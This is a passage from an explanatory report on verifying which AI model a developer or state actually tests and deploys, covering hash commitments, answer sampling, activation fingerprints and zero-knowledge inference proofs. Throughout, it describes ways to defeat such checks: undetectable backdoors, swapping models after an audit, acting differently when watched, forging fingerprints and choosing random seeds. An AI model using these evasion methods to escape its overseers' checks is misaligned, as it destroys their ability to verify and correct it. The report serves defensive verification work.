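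In the main experiments, on four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, this method worked much better than reading natural style. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught on average 99.9 per cent of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5 per cent on general questions and all of them on programming. The worst result for any pair of models was 87.4 per cent. For three of the four models, it also caught at least 91 per cent of quantised copies. But it caught the 8-bit copy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 3.6 per cent of the time on programming tasks.

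The fingerprint survived reordered sentences and deleted words. Translating the summaries into another language and back removed part of it, and the average detection rate on mathematics fell to 79 per cent. Forgery was a bigger problem. When the researchers trained a different model to imitate published summaries, the auditor accepted up to 63 per cent of the imitations, depending on the pair of models.

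The method also needs the provider's help, and it verifies only the summary. A provider could use the claimed model to generate the summary and a substitute to generate the answer. Ruling that out requires some control over the provider's machines, such as a secure enclave.

### Choosing the questions

How well these tests work also depends on which questions the evaluator asks. *Trust from afar*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how many questions it took to detect changes to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It tested fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions, as well as a system that switched between models. The choice of questions mattered more than the type of modification. The switching system went undetected when the questions consisted of repeated tokens, but a single mixed set of questions exposed it. GPT-2 is tiny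 by current standards, so larger models may need a different number of questions.

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The one in the GPT-2 study passed every ordinary set of questions, but the researchers detected it with a single question designed around the trigger. An evaluator facing a dishonest developer will not know the trigger and may have no practical way to find it.

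In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a classifier can be given a backdoor that testers cannot detect from its answers. Their construction uses digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the key holder wants. To find an input on which the two classifiers disagree, an evaluator would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible amount of computing can do. An evaluator who could compare the two sets of weights would at least see that they were different.

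A company with a large model can also defeat questioning in a simpler way. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that shows an auditor one model and then replaces it with another. The only constraint is that the new model must give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, since the auditor could repeat them.

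How much this constrains the company depends on how flexible its models are. Suppose a bank can use only rules that approve applicants above some income. If it refuses an applicant who earns £39,000 and approves one who earns £40,000, those two answers determine nearly all its others. But if a model can fit any pattern, its answer to one question implies nothing about its answer to the next. If there are a million possible questions and the auditor has asked a thousand, the company can change the other 999,000 answers at will.

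Godinot and colleagues proved that for such models, no strategy for choosing questions can do better than picking them at random. Their proof concerns yes-or-no classifiers and measures of fairness, such as whether a bank approves men and women at the same rate. It applies to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable because language models are far more flexible than a bank's loan rule.

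### Hiding the questions

A company can also behave differently while the auditor is looking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The service then looked cleaner to the regulators than it did to the public.

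Cheating of this kind takes little effort when the company knows the questions. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed in August 2026 makes this harder by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a long list of questions. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

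The sample also contains some verification questions, to which the auditor already knows the right answers, for instance from the company's public service. A company that wants to look better now has to alter answers throughout the list, and any alteration may fall on a verification question. If it alters m of N answers and there are k verification questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/N)ᵏ

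where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a verification question. One experiment used COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, and a simulated company that wanted to hide half of a racial disparity. With known questions it had to alter 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 verification questions caught it 68 per cent of the time. With hidden questions it had to alter 156 of 2,778, and the detection rate rose to 90 per cent. In many of the other experiments the rate roughly doubled, but it sometimes remained very low. On a hate-speech dataset with a small minority group, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

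These experiments used simple classifiers. Swapping a whole language model raises a further difficulty. The company knows that the whole list belongs to an audit, so it could answer every question with the claimed model while serving a substitute to the public. Hiding the sample would then not help the tester detect the swap.

The verification questions could still expose the switch if the auditor had already asked them on the public service without the company noticing. If the substitute answers 30 per cent of questions differently and q is 0.8, twenty verification questions would catch the company 99.6 per cent of the time. This works best with questions that have short, stable answers, since longer answers vary even when the model is the same. It cannot work for a model on a closed military network, where the auditor cannot ask disguised questions.

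### When the evaluator has no reference copy

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both require the evaluator to run the claimed model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Qwen or Gemma, whose developers publish the weights, but a state is unlikely to give a rival the weights of its best model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a method that does not need the weights. The tester first collects answers from an endpoint known to serve the real model, and from likely substitutes. Later the tester puts the same question to the suspect endpoint many times and uses the answers to try to detect a substitution, estimate the share of requests affected and identify the substitute. Between rival states, though, the inspected state would probably run the first endpoint itself, so the tester could not be sure that it served the real model. The tester would also have no sample answers from a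 substitute that the state had kept secret.

Inspectors could record the tested model's answers and later compare them with the deployed system's answers to the same questions. A clear mismatch would give them grounds to demand an explanation from the state. A match would show only that the two endpoints behave alike on those questions, and the state could have put the same weak model behind both.

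## What does a published hash of a model prove?

Comparing model files is stricter than comparing answers because it can show that two copies of a model are identical bit for bit. Few developers will hand over their weights, but any developer can publish a hash of them, a short string that a standard program computes from the file. The common SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string.

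### Committing to a model

A plain hash can give away a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a settings file in which only the temperature is secret. A rival could hash the file with every temperature from 0.00 to 2.00, which takes 201 guesses, and see which hash matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long secret random number, r, to the file, m, and publishes

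c = Hash(m, r)

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment such as c must be both hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals nothing about m, and binding means that nobody can feasibly find two different files that fit the same c. To open the commitment, the developer gives the evaluator m and r, and the evaluator recomputes the hash.

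A developer that wanted to open one commitment to two models would need a second model m′ and a number r′ for which Hash(m′, r′) equals Hash(m, r). It could prepare both models before publishing c, so any colliding pair would do. Finding such a pair is easier than matching a hash someone else has chosen, but with SHA-256 it would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A trillion computers each trying a trillion files a second would need about eleven million years. Older hash functions are weaker. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, yet a white paper by the gaming laboratory GLI (2023) still lists SHA-1 as one way to check the software in slot machines.

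### Checking one block of a large file

A developer that is willing to show an evaluator only a small part of its weights can use a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the weights file into blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root serves as the hash of the whole file because a change to any block changes every hash above it.

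To prove that a block belongs to the file, the developer reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The evaluator uses these to recompute the hashes up to the root. A 140-gigabyte model cut into one-megabyte blocks has 140,000 blocks and a tree 18 levels high, so the proof needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, also includes each block's number in its hash, which stops anyone from passing off one block as another.

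An evaluator can use this to spot-check a deployed copy. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so checking a few random blocks would probably reveal it. A narrow edit is harder to find. If a developer altered 100 of the 140,000 blocks, an evaluator who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 51 per cent chance of finding one.

### Day 1, day 30 and day 60

Suppose a developer publishes a commitment on day 1, submits its model for testing on day 30, and deploys it on day 60.

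On day 1 the evaluator learns only that the developer has committed to some file. The file could contain the developer's best model, an old checkpoint or random noise.

On day 30 the developer opens the commitment, and the evaluator uses its own computer to hash the files it received. If the result equals c, these are the files the developer fixed on day 1, unchanged. The match does not show that the files came from the declared training run, that they are the developer's strongest model, or that the test was good.

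On day 60 the evaluator copies the model files from one of the developer's servers and hashes them again. A match shows that this server stores the model the evaluator tested, but not that the server uses those files to answer requests or that other servers store the same ones. If the developer computes and reports the hash itself, a match proves nothing, because the developer has known the expected value since day 1.

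### What the commitment must cover

If the commitment covers only the weights, a developer can change the system's behaviour without breaking the match. Nevada's gambling rules deal with a similar problem. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* defines a slot machine's control program as any software that affects whether a wager wins or loses, including the code that generates random numbers. The equivalent for a language model is everything that affects the answer:

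| Component | What a developer could change if the commitment left it out |
|---|---|
| Architecture and inference code | How the software combines the weights, and at what numerical precision |
| Tokeniser and chat template | How the software cuts up the user's text and lays it out for the model |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that add or suppress a skill |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including harmful ones that apply only after a trigger |
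| Filters | Which requests and answers the system blocks or rewrites |
| Routing rules | Which requests go to another model |
| Sampling settings | How often the system draws unlikely words |

Some recent designs cover more than the base weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the model's hash also covers an adapter, and a signed statement ties each output to the system prompt as well.

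Developers change prompts and filters much more often than weights. If each component has its own branch of a Merkle tree, a developer can replace a filter and still show that the weights are the same. Whether the old test result still applies then depends on which changes the evaluator has agreed to allow.

### Why the date matters

A commitment is much less useful if the developer makes it after seeing the test. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a company uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its secret model is accurate. The company used the model it had committed to throughout, so there was no substitution to detect, but it had seen the test questions before committing and could prepare a model for them. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind. Of the nine published audit schemes they reviewed,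 six were at least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The developer commits first, then the auditor draws fresh questions at random, and only then does the developer prove how the committed model answers them. Suppose the auditor will tolerate an error rate of t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ. With n questions, the chance of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ is at most

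2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand. So if t is 5 per cent, a model that gets at most 7 per cent of the questions wrong almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 9 per cent.

The guarantee covers only questions drawn the same way as the test questions. It also holds only if the developer wants to score well. A developer that wants to look harmless can commit to a weakened copy even if it doesn't know the exact questions.

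The developer could also publish fifty commitments on day 1, each to a different model, and decide on day 30 which one to open. The evaluator should therefore require a single commitment for each declared model, and needs a way to find out whether the developer has made others.

A public append-only log helps with this because anyone can read it, and its operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. The log is itself a Merkle tree, so each time it grows, the operator can prove that it still contains all the old entries in the same order. Readers also have to compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest operator could otherwise show different readers different logs.

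If the evaluator only kept its own record of c, it and the developer could later disagree about what the developer sent and when. With a log, a third party can settle the dispute. *OVIG* uses a blockchain as its log and requires the model's owner to post the roots of the starting model and the training data before the work begins. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also requires a cloud provider to publish a commitment to its base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract. A log doesn't show commitments that a developer made elsewhere, so the agreement has to specify that only logged ones count.

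### What a match leaves open

A hash identifies a file, but the program that answers users may be running a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure hardware could hash the weights and the inference code at evaluation and again at deployment. They note that the comparison is possible without such hardware but easier to fake. Alternatively, the developer could prove that particular answers came from the committed model. In Guo, Qu and colleagues' *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model and must then provide proofs for a random sample of its answers. Such proofs are only as reliable as the commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, assumes that the commitment to the weights was computed correctly.

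A published hash also does not rule out a second model. A state would not publish a hash of a hidden model, and every check on the declared model would still succeed.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. If a developer saves the same weights in another file format or corrects a typo in a code comment, the hash changes although the model behaves exactly as before. Agreeing on one file format prevents some of these false alarms. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing, so that tiny numerical differences usually disappear. But a tiny difference can still move a weight across a rounding boundary, and one weight that rounds differently is enough to change the hash. If every weight in a 70-billion-weight model differed between two copies by a ten-thousandth of the rounding step, about 7 million weights would round differently.

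*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a different kind of commitment, which lets a verifier link a later checkpoint to an earlier one by how close their weights are. This would help an evaluator who wants to allow small updates. But models with close weights can still behave differently. For example, a little fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

### Signed models

Software companies already have a standard way to publish hashes of models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and the format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists the hash of every file in a model, which can include the weights, configuration,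 tokeniser and datasets. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Publishers can also sign through Sigstore, an open-source signing service that keeps a public log of signatures.

The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it. OpenSSF is working with another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add information such as where the training data came from and what hardware the developer used. The coalition's governing board approved the group's own paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

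A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It protects customers against an outsider who tampers with a model, but it doesn't stop a dishonest publisher from signing two different models. Signed manifests would still have helped in some of the 2025 cases. If LMArena had displayed the hash of the Llama 4 Maverick version it ranked, anyone who downloaded the public version could have seen at once that the files were different. A provider hosting Kimi K2 could have used a manifest to discover that its chat template was out of date.

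### Voting machines

Election officials have long used hashes to check for substituted software. In 2003 the manufacturer Diebold was caught installing uncertified software on voting machines in four California counties, according to Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*. Since 2005, federal guidelines have required manufacturers to give officials a way to check which software a machine contains. A federally accredited laboratory tests the software and records its hashes, and officials later compare these hashes with ones they compute from their own machines.

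Hash checks work when everyone follows the procedure. In September 2025, federal staff watched Cochise County, Arizona, check its main election computer, all its ballot scanners and a random sample of seven ballot-marking machines. Every hash matched (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report*, 2026). The manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), trained the county's staff but did not touch the machines. A similar review in Benton County, Washington, also found only matches (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026). These reviews show that the check is practical, but not how well it catches cheating, because neither county had any altered software to find.

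In 2020, a Texas state examiner following ES&S's instructions forgot to load the file of trusted hashes, and the checking program reported a match even though it had nothing to compare. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, traced the fault to a script that failed to detect the error message. He also found that the procedure for the main election computer compared its software with hashes made just after installation, so if someone had installed the wrong software, every later check would have matched. Mechler reported that ES&S staff had sometimes run the check in place of their customers, but ES&S told Zero Day that election offices had always done it themselves.

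Some hash checks of ES&S's ExpressVote machines failed because a small image file contained a different copyright date. The company told officials to count this mismatch as a match. Texas officials objected that a county could not tell a harmless mismatch from a malicious one and had to take the company's word. The testing laboratories eventually agreed that the difference was harmless. WhoWhatWhy reports that by then the federal inquiry had spread to as many as 18 more states. A developer that updates its AI models every few weeks could produce such mismatches often, and evaluators might get used to excusing them.

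Texas has since tightened its rules. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026) tells counties to get the trusted hashes from the state, which gets them from the federal commission. Counties must check new equipment on delivery. Before each election they must also check 5 per cent of the machines of each type, up to a maximum of ten. A county with 60 ballot-marking machines therefore checks three. If someone had altered one of the 60, the county would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and if someone had altered six, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one.

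A more basic weakness is that the reported hash may be false. Appel and Greenhalgh point out in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that a hacker who can replace the vote-counting software may also be able to replace the software that reports the hash, and make it give the expected value. They therefore recommend checking election results by counting a random sample of paper ballots by hand. An AI evaluator could similarly check a sample of answers from the deployed model against the committed model.

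### Slot machines

Casino regulators have more power over the machines they check. Anyone who operates an unapproved gaming device in Nevada faces disciplinary action under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020), and the state's gaming board offers casinos a *Hash Verifier* that hashes a game program and checks whether the board has approved it. The state accused the American Coin Machine Company of putting rigged slot machines at 60 locations between 1986 and 1989, and the company's owners lost their licences and paid fines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence*. But GLI, which certifies gaming software, calls the checks cumbersome and time-consuming, especially for a casino with many machines.

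People who build checks against cheating can also cheat. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris wrote anti-cheating software for Nevada's gaming board while secretly programming machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. He rigged 30 machines, according to Business Insider's *9 scandals that rocked the gambling industry*. Two rival states would therefore each want to inspect the program that computes the hashes and run it on a computer that the other side had not prepared alone.

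## Can samples of deployed answers be checked against the committed model?

A matching hash shows that a server stores the right model files, but the server may still use something else to answer requests. To test for this, an evaluator can sample the system's answers and check whether the committed model would have produced them. Most such checks need the developer's help, because only the developer can supply the random numbers behind an answer or a proof about secret weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one defence against dishonest serving that a customer could run alone, Gao and colleagues' comparison of answer distributions.

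### How many answers to check

Suppose a developer switches a fraction f of its answers to another model, and the evaluator can recognise every switched answer. Then n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a developer switches a small fraction f of its answers, the evaluator needs roughly 3/f checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. That is about 300 checks if f is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if the developer switches one answer in a thousand. The number of checks needed hardly depends on whether the service gives a million answers a day or a billion.

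Real tests miss some switched answers. If a test recognises only a share d of them, the probability of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ, so an evaluator whose test recognises half of them needs about twice as many checks to reach the same probability. False alarms also accumulate over many checks, as they do over many developers.

The developer also has to commit to its log of answers before the evaluator draws the sample. Otherwise, it could use the committed model only for the sampled answers.

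### Why an exact rerun fails

Even when everyone is honest, the obvious check of giving the committed model the same prompt again often produces an answer that differs from the deployed one.

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. On a calculator that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

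A model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. Their order depends on the chip type, the software, and how many other users' requests the server processes in the same batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other users' requests can also affect which parts handle a token.

The resulting errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, an error can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the output then continues from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran the same input 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The experiment used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but it still produced 80 different outputs.

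Thinking Machines Lab also showed how to remove much of this variation. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a chip, can be written to give identical results whatever the batch size. If the developer and the evaluator use such kernels with the same model, software and type of chip, the evaluator can rerun an answer once and require an exact match. But large services often mix several types of chip and use customised software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that evaluators will still need statistical checks that tolerate small numerical differences.

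### Rerunning an answer with the same random numbers

DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, checks samples of deployed answers against the committed model. It requires a reference copy of the model and each answer's random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random draws.

To choose the next token, the model first gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Many programs then use the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

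total for token i = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate every gᵢ, so the choice of token is no longer random to them.

The evaluator feeds the served answer to the reference copy and works out which token the model should have picked at each position, given the text before it. Because the reference copy does not have to generate the text, it can process all the positions at once, often three to five times faster than generation. One unexpected token does not invalidate the rest of the check, because each later position is computed from the text the developer actually served.

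If token v should have won and the developer served token c, the evaluator records the post-Gumbel logit difference:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the reference copy gives "river" a logit of 5.0 and "stream" 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to "river" and 0.9 to "stream". The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the next token should be "stream". If the deployed answer has "river" instead, δ is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. A rounding error of 0.01 could not have changed which total was higher, but a different set of weights easily could. A single mismatch proves little, so the evaluator caps very large differences, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

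In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between provider and evaluator. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, counting only false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the test separates honest from altered runs perfectly. For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of a short answer. The researchers did not test substituting a different model. A smaller model should be easier to detect than a quantised copy, but a neighbouring checkpoint might not be.

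Subtler changes took more tokens to detect. When the researchers reduced only the precision of the KV cache, the model's stored notes on the earlier text, DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With changes this small, over 95 per cent of tokens often stayed the same. An evaluator who needs several thousand tokens must usually pool many answers, and a developer that alters only a few of them can again escape detection because the unaltered answers dominate the average. The sampling formula works best for changes that can be detected within a single answer.

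Knowing the seed makes a substitute much harder to disguise. Without it, an evaluator can measure how surprising the served tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its average surprise matched the original's. Detection by that test then fell almost to chance, while DiFR still detected the substitution.

DiFR was weakest on mixed hardware. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave noticeably different results on Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips. When the researchers accepted both as honest, the usual score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose one token in a hundred at random from the top two candidates. Matching the hardware solved both problems, as did giving more weight to rare large differences. One honest program for running the model differed from the others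 about as much as the lower-precision KV cache did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Two states that relied on DiFR would have to agree beforehand on which software and chips count as honest.

The developer must also accept seeds from outside and disclose how it draws random numbers. If it picked the seed itself, it could try many and keep one that fit the answer it wanted to give. Outsiders can already check greedy answers, which need no seed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only when a customer asks for greedy decoding.

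### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Many slightly different computations lead to the same token, so a served token is a coarse record of the computation that produced it. A model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, are much more sensitive to small differences. While generating an answer, a developer can save a compressed summary of the activations, called an activation fingerprint. The evaluator then runs the answer through the reference copy and compares fingerprints.

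TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the network's last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the whole list of activations, a, by a random matrix P that both sides know. The evaluator does the same with the reference copy's activations, â, and measures the distance

‖Pa − Pâ‖

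The matrix might shrink a list of 4,096 numbers to 8, but random matrices tend to preserve distances well enough for the comparison to work. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens. To detect the lower-precision KV cache equally well, it had to store only about 0.3 bytes per token on matched hardware. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

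But a matching fingerprint shows only that the committed model can process a text, not that it wrote the text. A state could answer a request with a secret, stronger model, then run the finished answer through the committed model, save the activations, and hand over a fingerprint that matches perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authorship.

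This trick is pointless for a vendor, which would save nothing because it would still have to run the expensive model on every token. A state that wants to conceal an ability would gladly bear that expense. The token check is a better defence against the trick, since a stronger model's tokens would often differ from those the committed model generates with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when the stakes are high.

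In some schemes, the provider can also cheat by using one model for the answer and another for the fingerprint, because it computes the fingerprint only on request, after serving the answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) therefore requires the provider to commit to a trace of the model's internal features before the verifier's query. Even so, the paper claims only that a cheating provider either gets caught or uses as much computing as an honest one. That guarantee again deters vendors better than states.

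### Proofs for secret weights

DiFR and activation fingerprints both require a reference copy of the model. A developer that will not share its weights can instead give the evaluator a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce a certain answer to a certain prompt. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. *Trust from afar* proposes attaching such a proof to every response, so that a provider cannot switch models between the audit and ordinary use.

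An evaluator can check a long computation without repeating it by using a random test that a wrong result rarely passes. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a developer claims that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The evaluator picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed product by the same numbers gives 63 and 145, so the claim is false; the 51 should be 50. For large matrices, this test takes far less work than computing the product again. Proof systems run related tests on committed numbers, which the evaluator never sees, and choose the random values from a range so large that a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

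Until recently such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run of the network) of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. At that rate a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Proving has since become much faster. For a model of the same size, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving training runs, reports taking 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covered on 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights.

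In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a response. The researchers demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares the model's name but covers a different checking method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 chip to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. FlashProve is faster in batches. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives a rate of 111 tokens per second for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens handled together, or about nine seconds per text.

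Solberg's own system, Sable, appeared in the same month:

| System | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one forward pass | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

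The systems prove different things, so their times are not directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a provider can cut an answer short and still have a valid proof of the shorter one. Sable covers every token the model generates, the rule for when to stop, and the random draws. Its proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer and costs 6.4 US cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one discloses a little about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits a customer who wants to check a company that hosts a public model, while FlashProve is closer to what a state with secret weights would need.

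### Which model does the proof describe?

FlashProve and Sable avoid the rounding problem by rewriting the model in whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, but this changes the model slightly. On ordinary text, the most likely next token from Sable's rewritten model differed from that of the original 16-bit Qwen2.5 model at 13.7 per cent of positions. For FlashProve, the figures were 6.8 and 9.4 per cent on two sets of text. The effect on test scores can be small. When Solberg converted two Qwen3 models, they scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

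A developer that uses these systems has to serve the whole-number version, because otherwise its proofs apply to a model that nobody uses. The evaluator should run its safety tests on that version for the same reason. It is also somewhat slower to serve. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's software generated tokens at 79 per cent of the rate of an ordinary 8-bit version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to leave the served model unchanged. The provider runs its usual software, records the computation and then proves only a random sample of steps, each to within an agreed margin for rounding. This makes the guarantee looser, and with the default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch vendors that route whole requests to a cheaper model, but an evaluator worried about a few dangerous sentences would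 want a much lower limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. The method is also still at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

The samples are this large partly because the provider derives them from a hash of its own records. If it dislikes a sample, it can alter a record slightly and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. When half the steps are bad, 105 random steps miss all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is only about 2⁻⁴¹. (The provider proves 105 steps in each of three groups, for a total of 315.) If the evaluator drew the sample with its own random numbers, the provider would get only one attempt, and 20 steps would be enough to reduce its chance of escaping detection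 to less than one in a million.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also has the provider prove only part of each computation. The provider seals a record of the whole run, then proves a few randomly chosen layers, the successive stages of the network. This made proofs feasible for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, but it can miss narrow changes. If a provider altered one of that model's 80 layers and the evaluator checked eight, the evaluator would find the alteration only 10 per cent of the time.

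A proof must also be tied to the right request. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies services that sell scores from reward models, which rate other models' answers. The researchers attached an ordinary inference proof to a service record and then changed details of the record, such as the request or model checkpoint it referred to. The proof remained valid after all six kinds of change they tried, so a provider could attach a genuine proof to a different answer. Their scheme ties the proof to the request, the committed weights and the numerical settings, and it rejected all six kinds of change. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, generating a proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and auditors could check it in 2 to 5 seconds.

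A correct proof does not identify the machine that first wrote the text. Song describes the provider's claim as having a computation that fits the committed model. A provider may draft an answer with a model that needs less compute, then run the committed model to check it. Song treats this as legitimate if every token follows the committed model's sampling rule. An evaluator need not object when the committed model and an outside seed together determine every token, because the tested model would then have given the same answer.

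### Proving only a random few

A proof that takes dozens of times as long to generate as the answer is impractical for every request but feasible for a small sample. IMMACULATE, the scheme Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on this. The provider commits to its model, logs the logits behind each choice in every answer, and sends the customer a commitment to those logits. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer then reveals itself and demands a proof for the answer it has just received. By then the provider has committed to the logits and cannot change them.

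To produce the proof, the provider recomputes the answer with the committed model at full precision, forcing it to follow the served answer's tokens. At each step, the provider compares the logged logits with the recomputed ones. The difference can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the committed model gives "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, and the logged values imply 50 per cent each, the distance is 0.1. The auditor sees only the distribution of these distances across the answer, which Guo and colleagues call the logit distance distribution, and does not learn the weights or the logits.

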